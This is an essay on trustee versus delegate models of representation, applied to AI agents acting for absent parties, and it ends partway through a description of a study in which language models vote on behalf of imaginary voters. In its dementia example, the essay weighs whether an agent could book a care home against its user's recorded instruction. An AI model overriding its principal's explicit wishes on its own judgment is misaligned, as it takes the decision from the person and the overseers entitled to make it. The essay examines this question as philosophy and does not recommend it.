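# Trustee and Delegate Models for AI Agents Acting for Those Who Cannot Speak

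## The trustee and delegate models of representation

The trustee and delegate models are two accounts of how representatives should act when the people they represent want one thing and they think another would be better. Delegates follow the stated wishes of the people they represent, while trustees do what they themselves judge to be good, even against those wishes. Both terms are part of a long debate about legislatures, whose best-known text is the politician Edmund Burke's 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol. Guardians, doctors and lawyers face the same choice, as do designers of AI agents, which are software systems, usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks such as paying bills or booking appointments with little supervision.

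Choosing between the two models becomes harder when the agent acts for an absent party, meaning someone whom a decision affects but who cannot instruct or correct the agent. Absent parties include patients who have lost mental capacity, animals, and people not yet born. Unlike voters, they cannot write to a representative whose actions they dislike or choose someone else at the next election.

Suppose a retired teacher in the early stages of dementia sets up an AI agent to run her household. It pays her bills, orders her food and books her carers. She records one firm instruction: she wants to stay in her own house, and the agent must never arrange a place in a care home. Three years later she no longer understands questions about where she lives. She has fallen on the stairs twice in a month, and a kitchen sensor has shown that the gas was left on all night. A good care home nearby has a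 room free until Friday. Her daughter, who lives abroad, can change the agent's settings or switch it off, but is not answering messages.

The teacher's instruction is an expressed wish, a preference that the party has stated or shown in its behaviour. The conclusion that she would be safer and more content in the care home is a judged interest, which is what someone other than the party concludes would be good for it. An agent acting as a delegate keeps her at home and buys more care, while one acting as a trustee may book the room in the care home.

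### Burke's argument against binding instructions

Burke came to represent Bristol almost by accident. Since 1765 he had sat for Wendover, a small borough whose voters were Lord Verney's tenants and did as he told them. In 1774 Verney ran short of money and could not nominate Burke again. According to the editor's note to Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, two merchants nominated him in Bristol, Britain's second port, after polling had begun. He won one of the city's two seats and spoke to the voters when the poll closed on 3 November.

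Henry Cruger, the merchant who won the other seat, had just told the same crowd that he favoured instructions, which are orders from constituents telling a member how to vote. Burke said he regretted that his colleague had raised the subject when there was so little time for it, and that he now owed the voters a clear explanation of his own view (reprinted in Bristol Ideas, 2022).

Burke held that constituents' wishes should have great weight with a member, who should prefer their interest to his own in every case. But he described the member's judgment as a trust from Providence and said the member must answer for abusing it. In Burke's view, a representative owes his constituents that judgment as well as his hard work, and one who gives it up to please them "betrays, instead of serving" them.

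Burke then answered the objection that a member's will ought to give way to the will of those who sent him. He agreed that if government were a matter of will, the voters' will should prevail. But he held that lawmaking is a matter of reason and judgment, and in the passage that the University of Chicago Press reproduces he asked what sort of reason it could be "in which the determination precedes the discussion". Under binding instructions, one set of men would hear the arguments at Westminster after another set, perhaps three hundred miles away, had already settled the result. Constituents were entitled to give an opinion, and a member should always consider it seriously. But Burke rejected orders that bound a member to obey blindly, and to vote and even argue against his own clearest conviction.

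His last argument was that Parliament is the assembly of one nation and should be guided by the good of the whole. He contrasted it with a congress of ambassadors who each defend a separate interest against the others. In his view, the voters of Bristol choose a member, but once chosen he is a member of Parliament rather than a member of Bristol.

Burke claimed here that a representative should use his own judgment and that he should aim at the good of the whole country. Someone could accept either claim and deny the other. The distinction matters for the teacher's agent. Burke's objection to deciding before the discussion applies to it with some force, because the teacher gave her instruction before the falls and before the night with the gas. His claim about the nation hardly applies, since she set up the agent to look after her and nobody else.

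Burke's concession about will makes the case for the trustee weaker in private decisions than in public ones. Debate may bring out a better answer on a tariff or a treaty, but where an old woman lives, and how much danger she accepts to live there, look much more like matters of will.

Defenders of binding instructions argue that constituents send a representative to do something they understand and might have done themselves, so their purpose should guide the representative. They add that localities would seem to have little reason to elect members who did not act for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* names James Madison, later US president, as the thinker most closely associated with the delegate position. Madison warned that enlightened statesmen would not always be at the helm, and he relied on a large and varied population to dilute the harm that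 bad representatives could do. The delegate label fits him only loosely, because in the same series of essays he also hoped that elected representatives would refine the public's views, which is closer to Burke's position.

Burke soon acted on his doctrine by supporting looser restrictions on Irish trade, which Bristol's merchants expected would lose them business, and relief for Roman Catholics and imprisoned debtors. He also seldom visited the city. On 6 September 1780 he defended this record in a speech, telling the voters that he had upheld their interest against their opinions. Three days later, with too little support to win, he gave a second speech withdrawing from the poll. He returned to Parliament for Malton, a borough controlled by his party's leader. The second volume of his works, available on Project Gutenberg, contains both speeches and two letters from 1778 in which he tried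 to persuade the merchants to accept his position on Irish trade.

Bristol's voters could not dictate how Burke, their trustee, voted between elections, but they could refuse him another term, and in effect they did. The teacher has no similar opportunity to dismiss her agent later.

### Power over people who had no vote

Burke applied the idea of a trust to people with no say in choosing their rulers. In *Mr. Burke's Speech, On the 1st December 1783*, he supported a bill from the minister Charles James Fox that would have transferred the government of British India from the directors of the East India Company to commissioners named by Parliament. Burke argued that political power must ultimately benefit the people under it, which makes it a trust, an arrangement in which one party holds something for the good of another. Those who hold a trust must answer for how they use it, and they lose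 it if they stray far enough from its purpose. Because Parliament had granted the company its powers, Parliament had to answer for their abuse and could take them back.

Burke also described what happens when rulers have no contact with the people they rule. He told the Commons that the men the company sent out were very young and socialized no more with the people of India than if they had stayed in England. They came to make a fortune quickly and leave.

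In this scheme, the trustee is accountable to a third party that can remove it. The people of India could not dismiss the company, so Parliament would do it on their behalf. That arrangement has a poor record. The Commons passed Fox's bill, but the Lords rejected it within weeks. Burke then led the impeachment of Warren Hastings, the former governor-general, whose trial opened in 1788 and ended in acquittal in 1795. A third party can act for people who cannot complain, but it has its own interests and may take years to act.

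Burke also thought that people without votes might already be represented by a member whom others had elected, an idea known as virtual representation. Birmingham sent nobody to Parliament at the time, and *The Concept of Representation*, by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1967), explains how Burke could still think it was represented there. He believed that a country contains a few broad interests, such as the mercantile and the agricultural, and that each locality shares in just one of them. Pitkin calls these interests "unattached" because they exist as facts about the nation, whatever any particular person wants. On this view, Bristol's member represented the trading interest, which Birmingham shared, so he represented Birmingham too.

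Virtual representation depends on Burke's view that interests are objective, few and easy to identify, so that a stranger can look after them. Most later writers assume instead that people define their own interests and change them, in which case only they can say whether the stranger has got them right. British ministers had used virtual representation to justify taxing the American colonies, which elected no members, but Burke himself rejected that argument. In a letter of 1792 to the Irish politician Sir Hercules Langrishe, he explained that virtual representation requires shared interests and fellow feeling between the representative and the people concerned, and that it cannot last unless some people of the same kind have a vote. Ireland's Catholics had no vote, so in his view they were not virtually represented either. By this test, it is doubtful that virtual representation can help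 animals or people not yet born, because no member of either group votes.

### Pitkin's four views and her rule about conflict

Modern work on the subject still usually starts with Pitkin's book. She examined how people use the word "representation" and found four views of it. All but the formalistic view have their own standard for telling a good representative from a bad one.

The formalistic view concerns how a representative is authorised and held accountable. Authorisation is the act or procedure that gives a representative the right to act for someone. Accountability here means that the represented can penalise the representative or get a response from him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this view contains no standard for conduct in office. We can establish that the teacher validly appointed her agent without knowing anything about what it ought to do on Friday.

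On the symbolic view, a representative stands for people as a king or a flag stands for a country, and succeeds to the degree that they accept the representative. On the descriptive view, a representative should resemble the people represented, for example in background or experience, and is judged by how closely they do. On the substantive view, a representative is judged by whether their actions serve the interests of the people represented. The dispute between delegates and trustees falls under the substantive view, since some writers measure people's interests by their expressed preferences and others by an objective standard.

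Pitkin argued that the dispute cannot be settled by telling the representative simply to act as the represented person would act. In her example, Jones sends her to a financial conference because he is bad with figures. Faced with a decision there, Jones would give up in frustration and probably choose badly, but nobody would say that his representative had a duty to choose badly for him. Since the representative should not simply imitate Jones, she must either do what he would want or do what is best for him.

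She found several intermediate positions between complete obedience and complete independence. A representative might have discretion in routine business but have to consult before doing anything new. Or he might act as he thinks his constituents would want until they tell him otherwise, and then obey. This last position depends on a predicted wish, an estimate of what the party would choose if it could. A predicted wish lies between an expressed wish and a judged interest because it concerns the party's own preferences, but someone else has to work out what they are.

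Pitkin argued that each side of the dispute is right about part of what representation means. A representative who only carries out orders is a tool and does not act for anyone. If he ignores people's wishes altogether, he may be taking care of them, but they are not acting through him. She therefore held that the representative must act in the interest of the represented, use discretion, and respond to their wishes. He need not wait for a wish before he acts, but wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). She added that the represented must be capable of action and judgment, a condition that the teacher may no longer meet.

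Pitkin therefore held that a representative must not normally act against the express will of the people he represents. If he does, he must justify it to them by showing why what they want is not in their interest. If they have expressed no wish, he is free to use his own judgment.

Under this rule, the teacher's agent needs no special defence for keeping her at home, but it does need one for booking the room. A general belief that care homes are safer would not be enough, because she presumably knew that when she gave the instruction. The agent would need a reason specific to her wish, such as evidence that she had pictured frailty but never a danger of gas poisoning. The rule does not provide anyone to hear that reason, whereas Pitkin's representative explains himself to people who can respond.

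### Mansbridge on choosing a representative instead of controlling one

Pitkin treated the represented as a principal, a person or body whose instructions an agent is bound to follow. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge later asked how well this describes actual legislatures. Her *Rethinking Representation* (2003) draws on two decades of research on American legislators and distinguishes four forms of representation.

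In promissory representation, the traditional form, candidates make campaign promises and voters judge them by whether they keep those promises. In anticipatory representation, legislators do what they think voters will approve of at the next election, whatever they said at the last one. In gyroscopic representation, legislators rely on their own principles, background and common sense, and keep a steady course as a gyroscope does. In surrogate representation, legislators act for people outside their districts, as a gay member of Congress might for gay people across the country.

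Of the four forms, promissory representation is the closest to the teacher's recorded instruction, because only it ties the legislator to something the represented have already accepted. Under anticipatory representation, her agent could aim at whatever she would approve of afterwards, but she will never be in a position to look back and approve. Surrogate representation is the closest to the situation of absent parties in general. Constituents in other districts cannot vote a surrogate out, and a feeling of responsibility keeps the surrogate committed to their cause.

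Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, distinguishes gyroscopic representation from Burke's trustee model, which it resembles. In gyroscopic representation, voters pick someone who already wants what they want, often someone who seems much like them, and then leave that person alone. The word "trustee", Mansbridge wrote, implies a hierarchy in which the trustee knows better than the beneficiaries what is good for them, but a gyroscopic representative need not be wiser than anyone. Nor does a gyroscopic representative have to serve the nation. Voters could choose one for selfish reasons, because he will always vote for benefits to their own group.

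Mansbridge developed this into a general contrast between two ways of getting an agent to do what a principal wants. In the sanctions model, their interests conflict, so the principal must watch the agent, reward good behaviour and punish bad. In the selection model, the principal can find an agent who already has the right aims. This works when the agent wants, for reasons of its own, to act much as the principal would wish, and the principal has good information about those reasons or about the past conduct that reveals them. Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, argued that the principal then does better to put effort into choosing the agent and do little monitoring afterwards. The advantage is greatest when the agent faces unpredictable decisions, is hard to monitor and has to act flexibly. The version in the *Journal of Political Philosophy* (Mansbridge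 2009) adds that real elections always mix the two models.

Accountability means exposure to penalty or removal under the sanctions model, and a duty to explain one's conduct under the selection model. This explanation may be narrative, where the representative gives reasons without further discussion, or deliberative, where both sides ask and answer questions. The United States Supreme Court provides a pure form of narrative accountability, since its judges deliberate in secret and then publish opinions that set out their reasons.

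Part of Mansbridge's case against tight control concerns human motivation. In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci had people solve three-dimensional puzzles over three sessions. Some were paid for each puzzle in the second session. In the third, with the experimenter out of the room, they solved fewer puzzles than those who had never been paid. Mansbridge inferred that legislators and officials also work less well when tightly controlled. Solving puzzles is very different from legislating, and the finding gives no reason to expect that close monitoring would make software work less well, so this part of the argument doesn't apply to AI agents. The argument from efficiency still applies, but it depends on the condition about information, and a buyer may find it far harder to learn how an AI agent will behave in an unforeseen case than to learn what a politician with a long record believes.

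The selection model also needs some sanctions in a secondary role. Mansbridge took from the political scientists Matthew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz a distinction between "police patrols", in which a supervisor inspects continually, and "fire alarms", in which citizens and interest groups report wrongdoing when they come across it. Fire alarms take fewer resources, and she preferred them where representatives are mostly honest. But they depend on the people affected being able to notice a wrong and report it, and the teacher can do neither.

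### Rehfeld's three distinctions

The political theorist Andrew Rehfeld argued in *Representation Rethought* (2009) that the debate over trustees and delegates had combined three separate distinctions. The first is aims, or whether decision-makers seek the good of all or the good of a part. The second is the source of judgment, or whether they rely on their own view of how to reach that aim or on someone else's. The third is responsiveness, or how much the prospect of a sanction, such as losing an election, affects what they do.

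Burke's trustee seeks the good of the whole, uses his own judgment and takes little notice of threats. The traditional delegate is the opposite in all three respects. But these three traits are independent of each other, so there are eight possible types rather than two. The first three columns below follow Rehfeld's distinctions, but the illustrations are not his.

| Aim | Source of judgment | Responsiveness to sanction | Illustration |
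|---|---|---|---|
| Good of the whole | Own | Less | Burke's ideal member of Parliament |
| Good of the whole | Own | More | A legislator who votes as she thinks best for the country but gives way when an election is near |
| Good of the whole | Another's | Less | An official with a job for life who applies a scientific panel's advice on public health |
| Good of the whole | Another's | More | A minister who follows a party's programme for the country and would lose office by departing from it |
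| Good of a part | Own | Less | A volunteer who speaks up for homeless people as he sees fit |
| Good of a part | Own | More | A union negotiator who picks her own tactics and must win re-election by the members |
| Good of a part | Another's | Less | A friend who carries out a dead woman's funeral wishes |
| Good of a part | Another's | More | A branch delegate with binding instructions whom the branch can recall |

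The three distinctions are also independent of authority, meaning who has the right to make the final decision. Rehfeld used this to identify two types of representative that sound contradictory. An instructed trustee represents voters who have the right to command him and who tell him to use his own judgment for the good of the nation. No one has the right to command an independent delegate, but he chooses to vote as a majority of his district would like. If the teacher had instead recorded the message "When the time comes, do whatever you think is best for me," her agent would have been an instructed trustee, and it would have been obeying her if it followed that instruction and overrode her judgment.

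Mansbridge (2011) replied two years later in *Clarifying the Concept of Representation*. She proposed replacing the term "trustee" with the selection model, in which gyroscopic representatives rely mostly on their own judgment and respond little to sanctions. These representatives occupy two rows in the table, one for each aim, because they may serve the whole or a part. Her deeper objection was to the focus on the individual representative. She wanted scholars to study the relationship between representatives and constituents and the larger system around both, including unelected representatives.

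Rehfeld (2011), in *The Concepts of Representation*, replied that concepts should isolate one side of the relationship at a time, and that a lack of known examples is no reason to discard a type. He also wanted concepts that apply beyond democracies. For agents that act for absent parties, Rehfeld's argument about types is stronger than Mansbridge's. Categories that stay close to what American legislators do would exclude most of these cases, while his three distinctions apply to anyone who makes decisions for others. But Mansbridge is right that the table omits how the representative got the role and who can replace it, and those facts may matter more than the type when the represented party is absent.

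The teacher's agent can now go into the table. She set it up for her own benefit, so it aims at the good of a part. An agent that aimed at the good of the whole would have to consider the neighbours whom a gas explosion might kill, and perhaps the other patients waiting for the room. If the agent keeps her at home because she said so, it relies on another's judgment, the one she made three years earlier. If it books the room because it thinks she would be better off, it relies on its own judgment. She cannot now penalise it in either case. The obedient agent therefore belongs in the same row as the friend who carries out a dead woman's wishes, and the disobedient agent in the same row as the volunteer who speaks for homeless people. Neither agent fits the traditional model of the delegate, whom constituents can recall, or Burke's model of the trustee, who served the nation.

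The daughter, however, can change the agent's settings or switch it off. If that prospect affects the agent's decisions, the agent moves to one of the more responsive rows, but it is responding to the daughter's approval. The teacher is still the beneficiary, the party for whose good the agent acts, but the daughter has become a principal, and she may have her own reasons for wanting her mother in a care home or for wanting the fees to stay in the family. Rehfeld's third distinction concerns how far sanctions affect a representative, not who can impose them. An agent whose decisions take no account of the off switch stays in the less responsive row, however easily the daughter can use the switch.

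## What changes when the represented party cannot answer

The teacher left her agent one clear sentence about where she wanted to live. Few absent parties leave that much guidance. Some have never had language, and others do not exist yet. The arguments for delegates and trustees came from disputes about representing voters, and their strength depends on the kind of absent party.

### Three kinds of silence

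People who have lost mental capacity once spoke for themselves. Besides the teacher's recorded instruction, her agent could draw on old letters, or on friends who remember what she thought of her own mother's care home. Her behaviour still shows preferences too, as she may be calm in her kitchen and frightened in a strange room. The agent may therefore have evidence of what she wanted then and what she wants now, and the two may conflict.

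Animals do not give instructions, but they express wishes through their behaviour, as when a dog pulls towards one gate and backs away from another. Such behaviour is evidence only about things the dog can perceive, so it does not reveal a view on a vaccination programme. Infants are in much the same position, except that most will later be able to say what they think of how adults treated them.

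People not yet born have left no evidence of their wishes. Anyone who says what the people of 2150 want is predicting their wishes or judging their interests, with no record or behaviour to check the claim against. *The Politics of Non-Existence* (Setälä, 2024) adds that future people cannot criticise the claims others make in their name. Nurses, by contrast, can object when a politician misstates what they want.

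### The case for the delegate

The case for following expressed wishes rests on the premises that each party is the best judge of its own good and that judging on someone's behalf invites paternalism. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their supposed benefit.

In *Representing future generations*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010) finds the first premise in John Stuart Mill, who wrote that each person "is the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests". Aristotle had an earlier version, sometimes called the shoe-pinching argument because the wearer knows best where a shoe hurts.

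The premise partly holds for the teacher, who knew better than anyone what her house meant to her. But she did not foresee the recent dangers, so her instruction is better evidence of what she valued than of what she would have decided this week.

Animals often don't know the risks of what they want. Vink (2019), in *The open society and its animals*, illustrates this with a nature park that closes to dogs after a lethal canine disease kills several wolves and a couple of pet dogs there. Dogs that are used to walking in the park still drag their owners to the entrance with their tails wagging. A representative who treated this as an instruction would campaign to reopen the park to dogs, and more dogs would die. Vink contrasts the dogs, which don't know about the disease, with people who use tanning beds. Most of those people know about skin cancer and accept the risk, so following their wishes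 respects their autonomy. Vink concludes that an animal's preferences should play a secondary role in its representation.

The example does not support such a general conclusion. The dogs are wrong about a disease they cannot detect, but that is no reason to doubt them about things they can detect, such as which bed is comfortable or which other dogs they would rather avoid. The animal may well be the best available judge of those things.

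Future people will presumably be good judges of their own lives once they are living them, but this does not help anyone who has to decide now. Thompson points out that the premise even works against future people, because if representatives should listen to the people a law affects, they can hear only those already alive. He counts this among the causes of "presentism", his name for the bias of democratic law towards present generations.

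The worry about paternalism is strongest for the teacher, who was a competent adult making a decision about her own life. Vink accepts paternalism toward animals provided that the trustee is beyond doubt the better judge of the animal's interests and uses the power only for those interests. In Vink's view, humans meet the first condition almost automatically because they know so much more about the world. The second is harder to meet, since human and animal interests often conflict and the animal cannot correct a trustee who abuses the role. A future person has made no choice that a trustee could override, but people now can do something similar by settling a matter so firmly that their successors cannot reopen it.

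Unchecked power is therefore dangerous in all three cases, even where the party is a poor judge of its own good or cannot judge yet. That danger is a reason to put checks on whoever decides, but the representative still cannot act as a delegate when there are no wishes to follow.

### The case for the trustee

Even if the delegate model fails for some party, the trustee model is justified only if no wish of the party's is available, somebody can know the party's interests, and the person or system judging those interests is reliable.

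Future people are the only represented party whose wishes are completely unavailable. The teacher left an instruction, and animals show preferences on many questions that affect their daily lives.

The philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, whose argument Vink takes up, held that a trustee can represent a party without instructions as long as the trustee has some reasonable beliefs about the party's interests. They required only judgments that are "better than random." A vet can easily make such judgments for a dog with a broken leg. For the teacher, a doctor can estimate the risk of another fall, but whether two more years at home are worth that risk depends on what she cares about, so no one can work out her interests without going back to her wishes.

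How confidently we can predict what future people will want depends on the subject. Thompson thinks it reasonable to assume that they will not want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. He is less sure that they will want national parks or, far enough ahead, that they will need renewable fuels. Human bodily needs are fairly predictable, but tastes and technology are not. This is awkward for the trustee model because future people, who most clearly have no wishes to follow, are also the party whose interests are hardest to know in detail.

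Setälä distinguishes two ways that representation can be unreliable. Misrepresentation is a mistaken or biased view of future people's interests. Negligence is a failure to take those interests properly into account, sometimes by people who understand them well. Setälä expects open debate among people with varied views to correct much of the misrepresentation but less of the negligence, because negligence comes from a lack of motivation. Decision-makers also cannot make up for the missing party by imagining its side of the argument, which Setälä calls "a rather poor substitute for deliberation with real people". Leaders can invoke future people in support of clean rivers or a restored empire because future people cannot contradict them.

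### Representation or care

Pitkin would have called much of this care rather than representation. According to Vink, she held that a represented party must have a will of its own, some ability to judge whether the representative is doing well, and the ability to initiate government action. Parents look after a baby without representing it, because the baby meets none of these conditions. The same would apply to a dog, and perhaps to the teacher now.

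Whether someone counts as a representative matters because, under Pitkin's rule about conflict, only representatives must justify going against the wishes of the party they act for. Someone who is only taking care of a toddler needs no special justification for pulling it away from an electric socket.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose reply Vink adopts, saw no logical reason why a represented party must be able to direct its representative. Trustees and attorneys commonly act for small children and for adults with severe mental impairments, who can neither consent nor give instructions. In *Infant Political Agency*, Campos (2019) goes further, arguing that even babies can be political agents because laws affect their interests and a third party can supply the understanding they lack. In Campos's view, the representative's actions then count as the infant's own.

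When a person or thing cannot authorise a representative, someone else can appoint one, much as a court appoints a guardian for an orphan. In *Speaking for Nature*, Brown takes this idea of "representation by fiction" from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Brown adds that although animals cannot assess what people claim on their behalf, other people can.

These replies may not extend to people who do not exist. Campos (2020), in *Representing the Future*, denies that anyone can represent them politically, because representation creates duties between two parties and one of them may never exist. A self-appointed spokesman could then attribute anything to that party. Campos also objects that trustees and guardians stand above the people they protect, whereas representation should treat people as equals. Campos proposes that legislators instead represent today's children properly,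 because those children share some interests with the children who will come after them. This at least gives legislators real people to consider, but the shared interests will shrink with time, and today's children can tell a legislator little about what people will need in a thousand years.

Feinberg seems right about the word "represent", since lawyers have long used it for acting on behalf of clients who cannot speak. But Pitkin was right that something is missing from the relationship. An infant can never tell an attorney that the attorney has got it wrong, and calling the arrangement representation does not provide anyone else who can.

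### Knowledge and care as a licence to speak

If a party can neither appoint nor correct a representative, the right to speak for it must rest on something else. The philosopher John O'Neill argued in *Representing people, representing nature, representing the world* (2001) that claims to speak for non-humans and future generations rest on knowledge coupled with care. An ecologist who has spent thirty years on a marsh has a better claim to speak for its birds than a passer-by does.

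The political theorist Robert Goodin had looked to citizens in general, arguing in 1996 that because only people can vote, the best realistic hope for nature is that enough people with enough influence come to treat its interests as their own. In teaching notes for Lancaster University in 2005, O'Neill connected this hope with Immanuel Kant's test of publicity, under which an action that affects others' rights is wrong if its principle could not be made public. People who argue in public have to give reasons that others could accept. A developer can hardly tell a public meeting that the marsh should be destroyed to make him richer, so arguments about wider interests, including those of birds and later generations, have a better chance there than in a private sale.

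The idea that one group can represent another's interests has a bad history. Husbands once claimed to represent their wives, and masters their servants. But according to O'Neill's notes, those wives and servants could speak for themselves and should have done so. Speaking for a party that cannot speak takes away none of its dignity, and adults legitimately, if imperfectly, represent the infants in their care. By the same reasoning, the teacher's agent should let her speak for herself on any question she can still understand.

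Saward (2006), in *Representation*, objects that Goodin treats nature's interests as facts that an attentive observer can discover. In Saward's view, representatives read interests into the parties they represent. They choose which features to portray, as a painter does, and the portrayal is never the same as the party itself. Unlike voters, a tiger cannot reject a representative's portrayal of it.

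A case in O'Neill's notes shows why it matters how a representative pictures nature. The forest department of the Indian state of Karnataka moved to remove 6,000 tribal people from their forests in Nagarhole National Park, arguing that they competed with tigers for game. Supporters of the removal spoke for nature as a set of protected species. Someone who saw the forest as a place that people and animals had long shared might have asked for something different. Brown warns that trustees who claim to know nature's objective interests tend to treat compromise as failure and try to close down debate.

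Saward shows that every representative chooses how to portray the party it represents, but some portrayals are still better than others. Starvation is bad for a tiger, however anyone portrays the animal. Expert knowledge can rule out many claims about what is good for a tiger, but it cannot settle whether to speak for the individual animal, the species or the whole habitat. An ecologist has no more authority on that question than anyone else.

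### The non-identity problem

Present decisions affect which people will exist in the future, a further difficulty that the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Each person grows from a particular egg and sperm. A major energy policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after enough generations, the people alive under one policy would be entirely different individuals from those alive under another.

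Suppose a country uses up its resources, and its inhabitants two centuries later have poorer lives that are still worth living. They cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Yet the policy seems wrong. Thompson concludes that the case against it must go beyond the interests of future persons and appeal to something like the value of future human flourishing.

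The problem also undermines any attempt to act as a delegate for these people. An agent choosing between conserving and depleting resources might try to follow the wishes of those affected. But different people would be born under each policy, and each group might be glad of the policy to which it owes its existence. The agent cannot find out whose wishes count until it has chosen a policy, so those wishes cannot guide the choice.

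Even if present choices did not affect which people will exist, they would still shape what those people want. Children who grow up without seeing a forest may never miss one. An agent that aimed only to satisfy future wishes could easily succeed by bringing up people who want very little, but that would not serve them well.

The difficulty about identity grows with distance in time. It hardly arises for a child due next month and does not arise at all for the teacher.

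Some moral theories avoid the problem because they do not depend on who exists. A utilitarian can compare the total welfare in two possible futures without asking whether anyone in particular is worse off. But Thompson objects that maximising total welfare favours adding more and more people, even if each of them lives much less well. He also doubts that such an abstract goal would motivate citizens, who respond more readily to the thought of harming someone. He is more sympathetic to a rule from the philosopher John Rawls's later work, that each generation should save for its successors as it would want earlier generations to have saved for it. Thompson thinks this is a good starting point, as long as nobody reads it as a promise to specific individuals.

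### Trustees of the power to decide

Thompson argued that because nobody can say in detail what future citizens will need, present citizens should make sure that future citizens have a way to decide it together. Under this idea, which he called democratic trusteeship, trustees protect future citizens' capacity to govern themselves and leave the rest of their welfare to them.

The less demanding version of the principle requires present citizens to leave their successors at least as much capacity for collective decisions as they have. Thompson modelled it on John Locke's condition that someone who takes land must leave "enough and as good" for others. The more demanding version requires each generation to give its successors as much control as it can without reducing its own. A generation that inherited a constitution almost impossible to amend could pass it on unchanged under the first version,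 but would have to make amendment easier for its successors under the second. Thompson did not choose between them, though he warned that the second might be too demanding.

Neither version aims to maximize popular control. Thompson allowed constraints on majorities where they are necessary for a settled and informed judgment. His principle also avoids the non-identity problem. It concerns the position of future citizens, whoever turns out to occupy it, so no one has to show that a damaged democracy made any particular person worse off.

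If future citizens need trustees, parliament is an obvious place for them, and two writers on environmental politics have proposed reserving seats there. Andrew Dobson suggested in 1996 that members of groups committed to environmental sustainability should elect representatives for the future. Kristian Skagen Ekeli objected in 2005 that such groups do not cover all of future people's most important interests. He proposed giving every citizen a second vote to elect representatives of the future, who could delay legislation.

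Thompson rejected both schemes. The number of reserved seats would be arbitrary because nobody can count the constituents, and proposals usually settle on about two, too few to have much influence. Dobson's plan would give members of the chosen groups two votes and everyone else one. Ekeli's plan treats voters equally, but the government would have to regulate strictly which groups and candidates could stand as representatives of the future, to stop parties from gaming the second ballot. Thompson thinks these faults arise because both writers tried to make representatives of the future look like ordinary members with their own voters, which meant giving up equal votes or free association.

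Thompson preferred to admit that these trustees have no constituents in the usual sense. His model was the tribunes of the Roman Republic, who stood outside ordinary politics and could veto laws to protect the common people. A modern equivalent might be an independent commission or an assembly of citizens picked more or less at random. It could require a government to publicly justify a measure that threatened future self-government, or temporarily halt the measure, subject to review by independent judges. Thompson conceded that future citizens could never hold its members to account. He hoped the duties of a well-designed role would substitute for that accountability, since people's attitudes often change to fit the roles they hold.

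The most direct objection is that nobody knows what kind of political process future citizens will want, just as nobody knows what kind of parks they will want. They might prefer proportional representation, frequent referendums or a parliament instead of a president. Thompson answered that his principle is compatible with all of these, and that present majorities should leave future citizens as free as possible to make such changes.

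This is a good answer for people who want some form of democracy. For people who would want something else, the trustee is still relying on a judgment about their interests, namely that it is good for people to govern themselves. That judgment assumes much less than a full account of their welfare would, and it is easier to correct because citizens who control their institutions can change them.

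A more serious weakness is that a society can inherit excellent institutions along with poisoned soil, leaving its members free to decide but with few good options. Thompson himself named toxic chemicals and foul air among the harms that future people will surely not want, yet trustees who guard only the democratic process could not challenge a measure just because it causes such harms. Someone would also have to act on the interests that future people are judged to have.

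Outside politics, Thompson's approach suits a party who will be able to decide later. A guardian can bring up a child without settling her religion or career for good, and a doctor can put off an optional operation until an unconscious patient wakes. The teacher will probably not recover from her dementia, so her agent may be able to delay a decision but cannot leave it for her to make later.

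## An experiment with language models voting as delegates and as trustees

An AI agent acting as a trustee relies on the judgment of a language model, which may have picked up political and moral leanings from the human writing it was trained on. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such leanings affect the votes a model casts for other people. Four models voted on behalf of the same imaginary Americans, both as delegates and as trustees, and the study compared these votes with the models' own answers. Voters are a good place to start, even though they are not absent parties, because anyone can ask a voter what she wants and find out whether her representative got it wrong.

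### Voters, policies and prompts

Fulay and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write biographies of 100 voters: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. One of the voters, Carlos Ramirez, is a 29-year-old manager at a technology firm. He is a registered Democrat, goes to a Protestant church and lives in San Diego with his younger brother.

The models voted on fifteen policies. Ten were contested policies on which experts have no settled view, such as raising the minimum wage, increasing immigration and regulating abortion more strictly. These came from a collection that one of the researchers, Michiel Bakker, had helped build for an AI tool that drafts statements a group can agree on. On the other five, Fulay and colleagues judged that experts largely agree. Experts support vaccinating schoolchildren, fluoridating water, keeping tariffs low and limiting carbon emissions, and they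 consider genetically modified food safe. Each policy had two opposite wordings, so a yes to one meant a no to the other.

The four models were GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and the smaller Claude Haiku. Fulay and colleagues first recorded each model's default, the answer it gives when not asked to represent anyone. They asked each model whether it would support the policy and whether it thought the policy would be "beneficial to society as a whole".

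For the delegate votes, the model read a person's biography and predicted whether that person would vote yes or no, so the delegate followed a predicted wish. Fulay and colleagues worded the request for a prediction in five ways, one of which was "Predict how this person would vote on the given issue."

For the trustee votes, the model judged how well each outcome would serve the voter's interests and scored it from 0 to 100. A formula then turned the scores into a yes or no vote.

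### The two utility formulas

A policy can harm someone this year but benefit them over thirty years, so Fulay and colleagues had to decide how much weight to give future effects. They used two methods, with three prompts for each.

In the first method, the model scores the voter's well-being in six successive five-year periods, once on the assumption that the policy passes and once on the assumption that it fails. If u₀ is the score for the first period and u₅ the score for the last, the total for each outcome is:

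U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The number α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 all six periods count equally. At α = 0.5 each period counts half as much as the one before, so the last has about 3 percent of the weight of the first. The trustee votes yes if passing has the higher total, and no otherwise.

In the second method, the model gives only a short-term and a long-term score for each outcome, and the total is:

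U(α) = α × u(short) + (1 − α) × u(long)

As printed, a high α makes the trustee far-sighted in the first formula and short-sighted in the second.

An example with invented scores shows the effect. Suppose a café owner would lose money at first from a higher minimum wage but gain later, when her customers have more to spend.

| Invented scores | Years 0–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
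| Policy passes | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Policy fails | 60 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

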